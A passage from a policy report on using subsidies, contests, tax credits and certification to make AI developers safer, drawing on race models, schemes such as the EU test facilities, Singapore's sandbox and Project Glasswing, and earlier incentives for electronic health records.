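| Half of one firm's computing | 9.9% | $74 million |
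| Three-quarters of one firm's computing | 10.1% | $200 million |
| 99% of one firm's computing | 8.3% | $4 billion |
| Half of both firms' safety computing | 8.5% | $59 million |
| Half of both firms' computing, if each keeps its own risk to 2.5% | 4.9% | $140 million |

Paying for three-quarters of one firm's computing makes the race more dangerous, mainly because the subsidised firm builds a more capable model. Its chance of causing a disaster rises from 4.9% to 5.4%, while its rival's hardly changes. When the subsidy covers 99% of the firm's computing, the firm is so far ahead that neither firm gains much from extra performance, and both become safer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single firm can make a disaster as unlikely as the sponsor wants.

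In this example, though, the sponsor would spend four times the value of the prize to cut the risk by just over one percentage point. It would also help one company dominate the industry. Firms in the model can't leave the race, so a smaller subsidy might be enough if the weaker firm would give up. On the other hand, the model assumes the prize has a fixed size. If a more capable AI system is worth more even without rivals, the subsidised firm will keep spending on performance after it has won.

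### Which firm to subsidise

Jensen and colleagues find that when a sponsor can afford to help only one firm, whether it should help the stronger one depends on the safety tax. They compare subsidies that halve the price of computing when one firm is twice as productive as the other at turning computing into performance. If the safety tax is moderately high, helping the stronger firm is best, because a bigger lead lets it spend more on safety. If the tax is low, both firms are willing to invest in safety, and widening the gap pushes the weaker one to cut corners. If the tax is very high, the sponsor should subsidise neither.

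These results assume that any firm can cause a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, helping the more productive firm is better than helping its rival, unless better performance makes a system much safer (θ below −1).

In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a sponsor's subsidy to the more cautious firm often backfires. In the paper's example, one firm expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as the other does. Subsidising the less cautious firm is safer at every level of the safety tax shown.

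If the cautious firm gets the subsidy, the reckless firm falls behind and cuts its safety work sharply to catch up, and the cautious firm may not be able to make up for this. If the reckless firm gets the subsidy, the cautious firm falls behind but gives up less safety, and the reckless firm has less reason to take risks because it is ahead.

The advice can change when the firms disagree about how hard safety is. Suppose one firm thinks safety is trivially easy and the other does not. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the gap between their beliefs is large enough, the sponsor should help the firm that takes safety seriously. This does not hold in general if the loser can also cause a disaster.

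Making a firm more cautious works better than strengthening one that is already cautious. In *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, an online explanation of the model, when one firm fears disaster more, its rival also becomes slightly safer because it faces less competition. A sponsor might make a firm more cautious by having it bear more of the cost of an accident, but the firm would then want more money to take part.

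*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and that they also responded to what their opponent had just done. A laboratory game can't show how a company's board would behave, but the result supports the main concern drawn from the model about subsidies that widen a lead.

### Keeping the money in safety work

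A sponsor can try to limit its subsidy to safety computing. In the table, paying for half of both firms' safety computing lowers the risk from 9.5% to 8.5%, and costs less than half as much as the general subsidy, which raised the risk. But even if nobody cheats, the firms also increase their performance computing by 18%, because cheaper safety means they can afford to build more capable models.

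Some firms will cheat, since safety and performance work use the same chips and an engineer can describe many training runs as either. If the firms can pass off 59% of their performance computing as safety work, the risk returns to 9.5%, its level without the subsidy, and above that share the subsidy increases the risk.

*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of later work by the same researchers, compares three remedies. A third party could subsidise only safety research, subsidise all of a firm's spending if the firm is certified as reaching a set level of safety, or penalise firms that fall short. According to the summary, certification and penalties can be much more effective than subsidising only safety research, both in cost and in the safety they produce.

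The last row of the table shows why. Each firm gets half-price computing for any purpose, but only if its own chance of causing a disaster is at most 2.5%. The sponsor no longer has to care which computing the firm calls safety work, because a firm that diverts too much to performance fails the standard and loses the whole subsidy.

This moves the difficulty from checking how a firm uses its chips to measuring how dangerous its model is. In the example, a firm that faked its certificate while its rival complied would gain about $26 million more than if it had complied too, and its subsidy would be about $75 million. If inspections expose 80% of the false certificates they check and the sponsor can recover only the subsidy, it has to inspect 43% of the time. If they expose fewer than 35%, even constant inspection won't deter cheating without a further penalty.

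Inspection would be cheap compared with these sums, even at $1 million a visit. For frontier developers, unlike the small firms discussed earlier, the main problem is the accuracy of inspection. No test available today could reliably distinguish a 2.5% chance of disaster from a 5% chance, so a real certificate would have to be based on specified safeguards and tests.

### Rewards and punishments between rivals

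Firms can also influence each other without a sponsor. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies this with evolutionary game theory, in which firms tend to copy the strategy that has earned the most. Two firms develop AI over many rounds until one or both reach a large prize. In each round, they divide product revenue b in proportion to their speeds. A safe firm pays c for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe firm pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, v.

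| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe firm earns | b/2 − c | b/(v + 1) − c |
| An unsafe firm earns | v × b/(v + 1) | b/2 |

The final prize matters far more than this revenue. The paper's main example has b = 4, c = 1 and a prize of 10,000 in a race of about 100 rounds. Suppose unsafe firms move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and have a 50% chance of a disaster that wipes out everything they earned. Two safe firms each average 51 per round, and two unsafe firms each average 38.5. If only one firm is unsafe, it averages 76 and the safe firm averages 0.6. Each firm therefore does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both were safe.

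The precautions cost only 1 per round, but a firm that takes them against a safe rival gives up 25. A sponsor using the basic contract therefore has to include the value of the lost lead in the firm's net cost, k. A payment that covers only the cost of testing will have almost no effect on a firm in a close race.

Whether firms need an outside incentive depends on how dangerous the technology is. If unsafe firms develop it 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (v = 1.5), safe conduct spreads by itself when the chance of disaster is above 78% (1 − 1/(3v)). Between 33% and 78%, firms would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads. Below 33% (1 − 1/v), firms earn more as a group by being fast and unsafe.

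Han and colleagues first let safe firms punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. The punisher loses some speed too. If both lose the same amount, h, the punishing strategy has the advantage over unsafe conduct when the chance of disaster is above roughly:

1 − 1/(3v − 2h)

A loss of 0.75 lowers the threshold from 78% to 67%. A loss of 1.5, which stops the unsafe firm completely, lowers it to 33%, so punishment then works wherever it is needed.

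Safe firms can instead reward each other, by sharing staff or knowledge. If this adds g to the other firm's speed and costs the giver h, the threshold is:

1 − (1 + g − h)/(3v)

With g = 1 and h = 0.5, it is also 67%. Rewards help only if they add more speed than they take away, whereas punishment can work even when it slows both firms equally. Safe firms can also free-ride on rewards, because a firm that accepts help and never gives any does better than one that helps. Few firms therefore keep giving rewards, though those that do can start a shift towards safety. A sponsor that pays from outside the race avoids this free-riding problem.

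Punishment does more damage when the risk is low. Below 33%, effective punishment suppresses fast development even though fast development would benefit firms as a group. Rewards don't have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the risk of a technology is unknown, and strong penalties once it is clearly high.

This advice depends on who suffers in a disaster. In the model, the reckless firm loses its own earnings, and nobody outside the race loses anything. A fast release that is "beneficial" by the model's definition could still injure patients. A sponsor acting for the public should count patients' losses, so slowing firms down would become worthwhile at a lower level of risk.

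*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) suggests another way to protect low-risk innovation. Firms can agree with each other to act safely, and only those that break the agreement face punishment. A subsidy scheme with penalties works similarly, since a firm that never joins owes nothing.

### What rewards cost to run

Rewarding safe firms costs a sponsor more as more firms behave safely, while punishing unsafe firms costs less. According to *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025), an institution that changes one player's payoff by a fixed amount spends that amount divided by the efficiency of its method. If the methods are equally efficient and each intervention costs $10,000, rewarding 90 safe firms out of 100 costs $900,000, and punishing the other ten costs $100,000. The cheapest plan is then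 to reward safe firms while they are the minority and switch to punishing unsafe firms once those become the minority.

The formula assumes that the institution knows how many players are cooperating. Safe firms in Han and colleagues' model likewise see, at no cost, what their rivals did in the previous round. A real sponsor would have to inspect firms, and switching to punishment would save less because the sponsor would still need to look for the few remaining offenders.

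*To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced the underlying race, includes a chance in each round that the public finds out a firm is unsafe and refuses to use its product. With the figures above, a 60% chance of exposure would make safety the better choice if firms cared only about product revenue. But that revenue is at most 4 per round, and the prize is worth 100. Han and colleagues report that adding this chance of exposure doesn't change their findings. Withholding one year's subsidy from a firm close to winning would probably have just as little effect.

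Two later models include the cost of monitoring developers. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), developers have a robust reason to behave safely only if monitoring stays affordable and the penalties are meaningful. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) finds that commentators who investigate developers can act as a mild form of regulation, unless investigating costs too much. Both results are consistent with the basic contract.

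Real firms also differ in how many competitors they face. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models the race on networks in which each firm competes with particular rivals instead of with everyone. If firms copy successful competitors, subsidizing a firm with many competitors would presumably influence more firms than subsidizing an isolated one, though the firm that others watch most closely may also need the subsidy least.

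### A contest for the safest model

A sponsor can use competition between firms by paying them to be safer than each other. For example, the auction by Bornstein and colleagues rewards the safer of each pair of models that meet a minimum standard. Economists call this an all-pay auction because every firm pays for its own safety work, even if it wins nothing.

In one version, each firm's total stake in the auction is equally likely to be any amount up to $1 million, and the reward makes up at most half of it. Suppose the minimum standard costs $500,000 to meet. A firm that values the reward at $200,000 will spend about $555,000, which gives it a 55% chance of winning. It spends $55,000 more than the standard requires because otherwise a rival could easily beat it.

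Bornstein and colleagues report gains of 20% in firms' spending on compliance and up to 15% in participation, compared with a regulator that sets the same minimum standard and pays nothing. They calculated both figures from the model's formulas and did not observe them in real firms. The participation gain almost disappears when the standard is very cheap or very expensive to meet.

The baseline therefore leaves out the reward money as well as the contest. A flat payment to every firm that passed would also attract more firms, so the 15% is weak evidence on whether a contest is better than an ordinary subsidy. The extra safety is better evidence for the contest, because a flat payment gives firms no reason to exceed the minimum. In the paper's experiments with real image classifiers, collecting more balanced data made the classifiers fairer. This supports the assumption that compliance costs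 money but does not test the auction.

Firms are less likely to divert money in a contest than under a computing subsidy, because a firm that spends its budget on performance rather than safety is likely to lose. But the winner can spend its reward on anything, including a more capable model. Competing firms also have no reason to do safety work that the regulator can't see, as in the earlier example of hidden and visible work.

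Measurement errors weaken the contest. If the regulator picks the wrong winner 20% of the time, being safer raises a firm's chance of winning by only 60% as much, and the firm in the example cuts its extra spending from $55,000 to $33,000. Bornstein and colleagues assume that the firm and the regulator test on similar data, and they leave the method of evaluation for future work. They suggest that audits and the threat of legal action could keep firms truthful. The payments to private regulators discussed earlier might help with those audits.

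A contest could also discourage firms from sharing what they learn, because a developer that publishes a cheap way to make models safer helps its rivals win the next reward. Shared safety findings are one of the best reasons to subsidise a rich developer, so a sponsor should reward publication separately or avoid contests for that kind of research.

### When safer labs race faster

Models from 2026 give more weight to the number of competing firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms.

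With few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because each firm can spend on safety as well as speed. Above a critical number of firms, the effect reverses. Firms then race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. In the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) account of the paper, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. A subsidy that helps new developers enter could therefore undo the benefit of one that makes existing developers safer.

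Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public AI project can make private firms more careful. A public project that gives priority to safety puts less pressure on its rivals. This finding is consistent with the warning against subsidising cautious firms, because cheaper computing lets a cautious private firm compete harder.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of a safety improvement firms would offset by developing AI faster. In the estimate, three labs each put half of their computing into making models more capable and 5% into safety. At that speed, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, an illustrative figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also considers 25%.

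If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept to their original speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing, so the risk falls only to 66%. Faster racing also cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the gain from larger improvements. If every lab has to put 25% of its computing into safety, capability research rises to 75% and the risk is still 54%.

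Gan probably overstates this effect. The labs in the model lose nothing when they take the extra computing from their customers, while a real lab would lose revenue. But the direction of the effect seems plausible, and it matches the 18% rise in performance computing in the earlier example. A sponsor that pays for safety research should measure changes in the pace of development as well as the amount of safety work done.

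Gan also calculates how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the expected number of catastrophes for a lab to accept it. If the labs acted together, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. A lab racing alone would require 0.083, or 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the lead, which paying for a lab's safety staff does not reduce.

Paying a single lab to slow down has limited value. If one of the three labs almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction from holding all three to that limit. A sponsor would do better to offer payments that take effect only when every major lab has accepted. It would then need to catch any lab that secretly sped up, and competition law might restrict such an agreement.

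Labs may be able to slow down without being paid. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. Under one possible arrangement, the leader pauses once it is a certain distance ahead of what is safe, and resumes when safety research or its rival catches up. According to Gan, the firms in this model can keep racing forever if the risk is low, and restraint is harder to maintain when capabilities are hidden. A sponsor could therefore pay for trustworthy measurements of each lab's capabilities, which would help labs see whether their rivals had paused.

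## Schemes that pay for AI testing and safeguards

Governments and AI companies already pay for testing and security work, but their schemes are very different from the contracts in the earlier examples. Most subsidize tests, tools or experts, and the firm gets this help whether or not its product turns out to be safe.

### The EU's test laboratories

The EU and its member states fund four networks of laboratories, called Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where firms can try out AI products in realistic conditions. The networks serve healthcare, food and farming, manufacturing, and cities. The European Commission puts their budgets at €40 million to €60 million each and more than €220 million in total. They accept products that are between a working prototype and a finished system.

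Any European technology company can use the laboratories, but small and medium-sized firms pay less. At TEF-Health, the healthcare network, these firms get a discount or, in some calls, free services, while larger companies pay the standard rate. LNE, the French national testing laboratory, deducts the subsidy from its price, so a firm can't collect the money and skip the test, which was the main worry in the basic contract. The sponsor still has to supervise the laboratories, but TEF-Health has only 52 partners, probably far fewer than the firms they could serve.

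Some of the prices in the catalogue for TEF-Health's open call are close to those in the earlier examples, such as the $10,000 invented test for the physiotherapy software. The catalogue lists LNE's evaluation of an AI system on test data at €6,000 to €12,000, and a check of its robustness at €3,000 to €6,000. More specialised work costs more. The Lyon hospital group, for example, charges €22,000 to €44,000 for a final evaluation of a surgical device.

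EU rules on small amounts of state aid limit each company to €300,000 over three years. That would cover the full price of 25 of LNE's most expensive evaluations on test data. The limit therefore seems unlikely to stop a small software firm from testing, though it could matter to one that needs clinical trials.

To qualify, a firm's legal representative declares that it is small enough, that its owners are European, and that it has not exceeded the aid limit. The firm also reports for itself how finished its product is. Experts then score the application on six criteria:

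| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The facility's services suit the firm's needs | 25% |
| Testing will bring the product closer to market | 20% |
| The product is new, with a feasible timeline | 15% |
| The technology is sound | 15% |
| The budget is realistic and the firm's finances are solid | 15% |
| The product meets an important medical need | 10% |

None of the six criteria measures how much harm the product could cause or whether the firm would have paid for the test itself. The financial criterion may even favor firms that would have paid anyway, because a firm with solid finances is more likely to be able to afford its own test. But the call covers only services that the market doesn't yet offer widely, so many applicants probably couldn't have bought the same test elsewhere.

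Assessing an application takes about 45 working days (nine weeks), and only then can the firm start looking for a suitable laboratory. That delay may be tolerable for a surgical robot, but a software firm whose supplier updates the underlying model every few weeks could have a different product by the time testing starts.

A firm whose product does badly in the test presumably keeps its discount, since the discount doesn't depend on the result. The firm has at least learned about the fault, and the law may still stop it from selling the product. But the sponsor has paid for information that the firm is free to ignore. The European Commission's overview of the facilities, last updated in September 2026, lists their budgets and services but gives no count of products tested, faults found or faults fixed.

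### Singapore and the UK

Singapore's scheme began in February 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran it with the AI Verify Foundation, which promotes AI testing. By May they had paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, and in July they turned the pilot into a permanent "sandbox". The sandbox covers applications such as chatbots, but not the general-purpose models they are built on.

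Singapore's scheme mainly matches firms with testers. Under the July 2025 terms in IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, guidance and introductions are free, but the tester may charge the deployer. IMDA was then "working towards partial funding" of those fees. It gave no amount, but one condition would be that the testing took place in Singapore. The AI Verify Foundation also listed "limited funding" among the benefits of joining, but its current instructions include no step for claiming a grant, and deployers choose a tester through commercial discussions. A deployer should therefore expect to negotiate its own price and pay most of it.

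IMDA's terms imply that some testers worked for free, hoping to win paying customers later. This saves deployers money, but it gives testers the same reason to be lenient that the auditors in Gujarat had.

Within three months, the deployer and tester must produce a case study for publication. It describes the product, the tests and the difficulties, but the two firms keep the results to themselves unless they agree to share them. IMDA could not base a payment on safety under these terms, because it doesn't know which products did well in the tests.

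The secrecy helps by letting firms that fear lawsuits look for faults anyway. IMDA also admits only applications that add something new to its knowledge of testing, so a medical note-taking product would probably not qualify if many similar ones had already been tested. Singapore is in effect paying for lessons that other firms can use. One lesson from the pilot, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), was that testing needs human experts at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This suggests that inspections won't become cheap soon, but it doesn't show that any of the 17 products became safer.

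In October 2026 the AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five testing firms, including PwC Singapore (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). Under the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It certifies that a firm can carry out particular kinds of test, not that the systems it tests are safe. The deployer still chooses its tester, as companies do under California's auditing law.

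In September 2025, the UK government also announced an £11 million fund to develop new ways of checking AI systems, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). The fund gives no direct support to deployers that only want their products tested.

A sponsor could gain a lot from cheaper inspections, because they make it worthwhile to enrol smaller firms. A cheaper inspection method would help every sponsor that used it, so funding its development seems a better use of public money than paying a rich developer to run its usual tests.

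### A tax credit for safety research

In March 2025 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that the US government give AI developers a tax credit for safety and security research. Under ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, the credit would be 25% of any increase in a company's spending on this research over the previous year. The company would have to publish its findings, except for details that could endanger security, and maintain a public policy on how it handles risks as its models become more capable.

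Suppose a developer raises its qualifying research from $10 million to $14 million. It receives a $1 million credit and pays the other $3 million itself, so it will do the extra research only if it expects to gain at least $3 million. The credit can therefore lead developers to fund research that nearly pays for itself, but it does little for the research that most needs a subsidy, where almost all the benefits go to rivals and the public. Because the baseline depends on last year's spending, the developer could also gain by alternating between high and low spending, as in the earlier example.

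ARI's own example shows that a credit covering a quarter of the cost might change little. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. Arbel puts the share the team received at 1% to 2%. If a credit had covered a quarter of the rise from 2% to 20%, OpenAI would still have had to fund the rest itself, equal to 13.5% of its computing power, and a company in a close race might well have refused.

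The duty to publish is the best part of the proposal. Other developers could use the findings, and outsiders could judge whether the company had done serious research. The policy requirement is much weaker, because companies must write and update a policy but can get the credit without following it.

The definition of safety research is also very broad. Its eight categories include human-AI collaboration, which a company could stretch to cover ordinary product design. ARI would leave the detailed definitions to the US Treasury and the tax authority, with advice from other agencies. A company that claimed the credit for work that didn't qualify would presumably have to repay it after a tax audit, but an auditor would need to understand AI research to notice the error.

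ARI wanted the credit to expire after ten years so that Congress would have to review it. In April 2026, more than a year after the proposal, Arbel was still arguing for the US to create a credit for safety research.

Arbel also suggests a tax credit for businesses that use certified AI systems, worth perhaps 10% of what they spend on them. Developers would have to get their systems certified for customers to qualify, so the government would not have to decide which of a developer's research projects counted as safety work. Foreign developers who wanted American customers would also have an incentive to get certified.

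The credit would be an expensive way to improve safety. If a developer sold $20 billion of certified services a year, the credit would cost $2 billion, and most of it would probably go to customers who would have bought the services anyway. People would also use AI more if it were cheaper, which would create more chances for something to go wrong. Arbel concedes that nobody yet has a complete set of standards for the certificate, and would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

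### Project Glasswing

The largest private scheme is *Project Glasswing*, run by the AI developer Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Open-source software is code that anyone may use, and volunteers maintain much of it.

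The project aims to fix flaws before attackers use similar models to find them. Most of the software is not AI, so the subsidy reduces the damage people can do with AI rather than making an AI product safer.

The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. They could easily have paid for the model, but Anthropic had not put it on general sale, so access was probably worth far more to them than the credits. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company admitted about 150 more organisations in June, each of which had to meet entry requirements. Its announcements do not require partners to fix a set number of flaws.

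Paying in credits suits the sponsor, Anthropic. Recipients can spend the credits only on Anthropic's models, so they can't divert them to marketing, and the credits cost Anthropic less than their face value if its prices exceed its computing costs. However, credits can't pay for the time a volunteer needs to repair a flaw.

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports flaws to their maintainers. The table compares its latest count with figures copied from the same dashboard in May by Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list.

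| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight reported flaws by November, according to Anthropic (2026). That share had doubled since May, but the number of unpatched reported flaws had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

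Patrick Garrity, a researcher at a company that sells data on software flaws, is much harsher in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, or 0.6%, and only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. But Anthropic had not yet reported most of those findings to anyone, so maintainers had no chance to fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists another 4,866 flaws as reported but not fixed, which makes the 217 about 4% of the flaws that maintainers knew about.

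The figures of 217 and 629 come from the same company on the same day. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that 217 is the number of flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report. The larger number better reflects how much software has changed.

The ledger is less useful for judging what the subsidy achieved. Under the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, a flaw counts as patched if a patch appeared after the report, whoever prompted it. The ledger also marks about 1,650 findings as duplicates. Garrity attributes these to other people finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, some of the repairs would have happened without the project.

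Many reports seem to have wasted maintainers' time. Anthropic says 94% of findings are real, but this figure covers only the 6,400 or so that outside security firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published assessments of 34 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were minor vulnerabilities, and nine still awaited a decision. Results from one project can't establish an error rate for all 680.

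Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That doesn't follow, because the project aimed to get flaws fixed before anyone exploited them, and a low number could equally mean that it worked.

Companies with paid security staff did much better than volunteers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Around the same time, open-source maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times the usual number of patches. The public count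 excludes repairs that partners make to their own products, which may be the project's best results.

Anthropic had made it much easier to find flaws, but not much easier to fix them. Mozilla both searched for flaws and fixed them, so easier searching led quickly to repairs. In volunteer projects, it created a backlog that may have slowed their response to serious reports from elsewhere, much as paying for visible safety work can draw effort away from less visible work.

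In October Anthropic began letting maintainers request scans and opt to receive unverified reports in bulk. By then it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and checked about 6,000. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for them. This clears Anthropic's backlog by moving the checking to the maintainers. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller project, confirms every flaw before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. The sample is small and KIberblick stands to gain from the comparison, but fewer and better reports seem more useful to a maintainer working alone.

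### Paying for people to fix the flaws

Anthropic has since started funding repairs as well. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for organisations that help open-source projects patch flaws, automate patching, or redesign software to rule out whole classes of attack. The fund began with a few large pilot grants. Funding repairs is closer to what maintainers need, but the grants are again in credits. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but someone who knows the project still has to decide whether to accept it.

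Much less of the support has been in cash. Of Anthropic's original $4 million, $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, and $2.5 million to two security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Those two programmes also manage a separate $12.5 million fund, which the Linux Foundation announced in March to help maintainers handle the large number of automated reports.

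Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into that fund, according to It's FOSS's *Anthropic Just Handed Apache $1.5M to Secure the Open Source Stack*. All of them depend on open-source code, and each would prefer the others to pay to secure it. A joint fund reduces this free-riding, though a company that gives nothing still gets safer software.

According to AWS, Alpha-Omega's earlier grants paid for full-time security engineers, audits, and better tools for releasing software. If an engineer cost $200,000 a year (a figure invented for illustration), $12.5 million would pay for about 62 of them for a year. Each engineer would then handle about 70 of the roughly 4,460 unpatched flaws, or one every three working days. That looks manageable, at least for engineers who already know the code, and it suggests that a fairly small amount of cash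 could make the much larger gift of credits more useful.

### Activity and safety

The table sets out each scheme as a contract.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who can benefit | What earns the support | What the sponsor checks | If the work fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU test facilities | EU and member states | Small and medium-sized European firms | Buying a test | Declared size, ownership and past aid; expert scoring | Firm presumably keeps the discount |
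| Singapore sandbox | Deployers, perhaps with some help from IMDA | Deployers with a live or planned application | A test and a case study | The case study, not the results | Results stay confidential |
| UK assurance fund | UK government | Inventors of new checks | Developing a new check | Unclear | Unclear |
| US tax credit (proposed) | US government | AI developers | Raising safety research above last year's level | Spending, publications and a written policy | Presumably repays the credit |
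| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Selected organisations with important software | Admission to the project | Entry requirements | No target for fixes |
| Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF fund | Seven technology organisations | Open-source maintainers | Security work | Unclear | Unclear |

Project Glasswing has the strongest evidence of safer systems. Mozilla's 271 repairs and the 629 patches in open-source projects are changes to software that people use, even if some would have happened anyway. They are only a rough measure of safety, because one serious flaw can matter more than a hundred trivial ones. The number of flaws found measures activity, as do Singapore's 17 pairings, its five accredited testers, and the EU's €220 million budget.

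The missing evidence on AI products themselves would be fairly cheap to collect. An EU laboratory that finds that a medical product misrecognizes spoken drug names could test it again six months later on fresh recordings. The second evaluation would cost €6,000 to €12,000 at LNE's listed prices. The laboratory could then publish how many products had improved without naming the firms. To find out how much of the improvement came from the subsidy, it would also need to test similar products from firms that applied but didn't get a place.

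## Measured results of similar subsidies outside AI

Three older programmes in other fields have measured results, which the AI testing schemes lack. The US government paid doctors and hospitals to use electronic records, a state insurer in Ohio paid employers to install safety equipment, and a charity in Uganda paid landowners to leave their trees standing. Each sponsor paid recipients of very different sizes and could check only part of what they did.

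### Electronic records for American patients

The HITECH Act of 2009 offered money to hospitals and doctors that made "meaningful use" of electronic health records. To qualify, a doctor had to not only buy the software but also meet 15 required measures, such as recording the medication allergies of more than 80% of patients, and five more chosen from a list of ten.

*Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, sets out how much doctors could earn from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, for adopting electronic health records. A doctor who started in 2011 could collect up to $43,720 over five years, beginning with $18,000 and ending with $1,960, while one who started in 2014 could collect $23,520. Doctors who waited until 2015 got nothing, and from that year Medicare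 also cut the fees of those who did not comply. Doctors therefore had a strong reason not to delay adoption in the hope of a better offer.

*The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records* reports that the share of general hospitals with electronic records rose from well under a third to more than 90% within a decade. Some of these hospitals would have bought the software without the subsidy for adopting it. To estimate how many, researchers led by Julia Adler-Milstein compared hospitals that were eligible for the subsidy with hospitals that were not. The figures come from the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

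| | Yearly rise in adoption before the payments | Yearly rise after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,268 eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| 851 ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

Annual growth in adoption rose by about eight percentage points more at eligible hospitals than at ineligible ones. If growth at eligible hospitals would otherwise have risen only as much as at ineligible ones, 6.4 of their 14.2 points of annual growth would have happened without the subsidy, so additionality was about 55%.

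The government paid hospitals about $21 billion, or roughly $5 million for each eligible hospital. An extra eight percentage points of adoption a year for five years comes to about 1,700 hospitals, so each extra adopter cost around $12 million. That figure is somewhat too high, because the money also encouraged hospitals that already had the software to use it more.

*Meaningful Use of EHRs Among Hospitals Ineligible for Incentives* (Walker, Mora and colleagues, 2016) seems to contradict this result. It found that EHR adoption grew at similar rates in eligible and ineligible hospitals between 2009 and 2013, but also that the gap between them widened. Both can be true if adoption grew by a similar proportion in each group. For example, if it rose from 10% to 50% in one group and from 2% to 10% in the other, both would have grown fivefold, but the gap would have widened from eight points to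 40.

Percentage points seem the better measure, because the ineligible hospitals started so close to zero that almost any increase looks very large in proportion. The comparison group is a bigger worry, because the ineligible hospitals in Walker and colleagues' study were psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, which may have had less use for the software than general hospitals did. If so, general hospitals would have adopted it faster without the subsidy than the comparison implies, and the true additionality was below 55%.

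The same offer worked less well for small, rural and independent hospitals, which adopted electronic health records more slowly. *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records* mentions their limited capital. A hospital had to have a working system before it could claim the payment, so the slower adoption looks like an example of the problem with paying in arrears that arises in the basic contract.

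### What the inspector found

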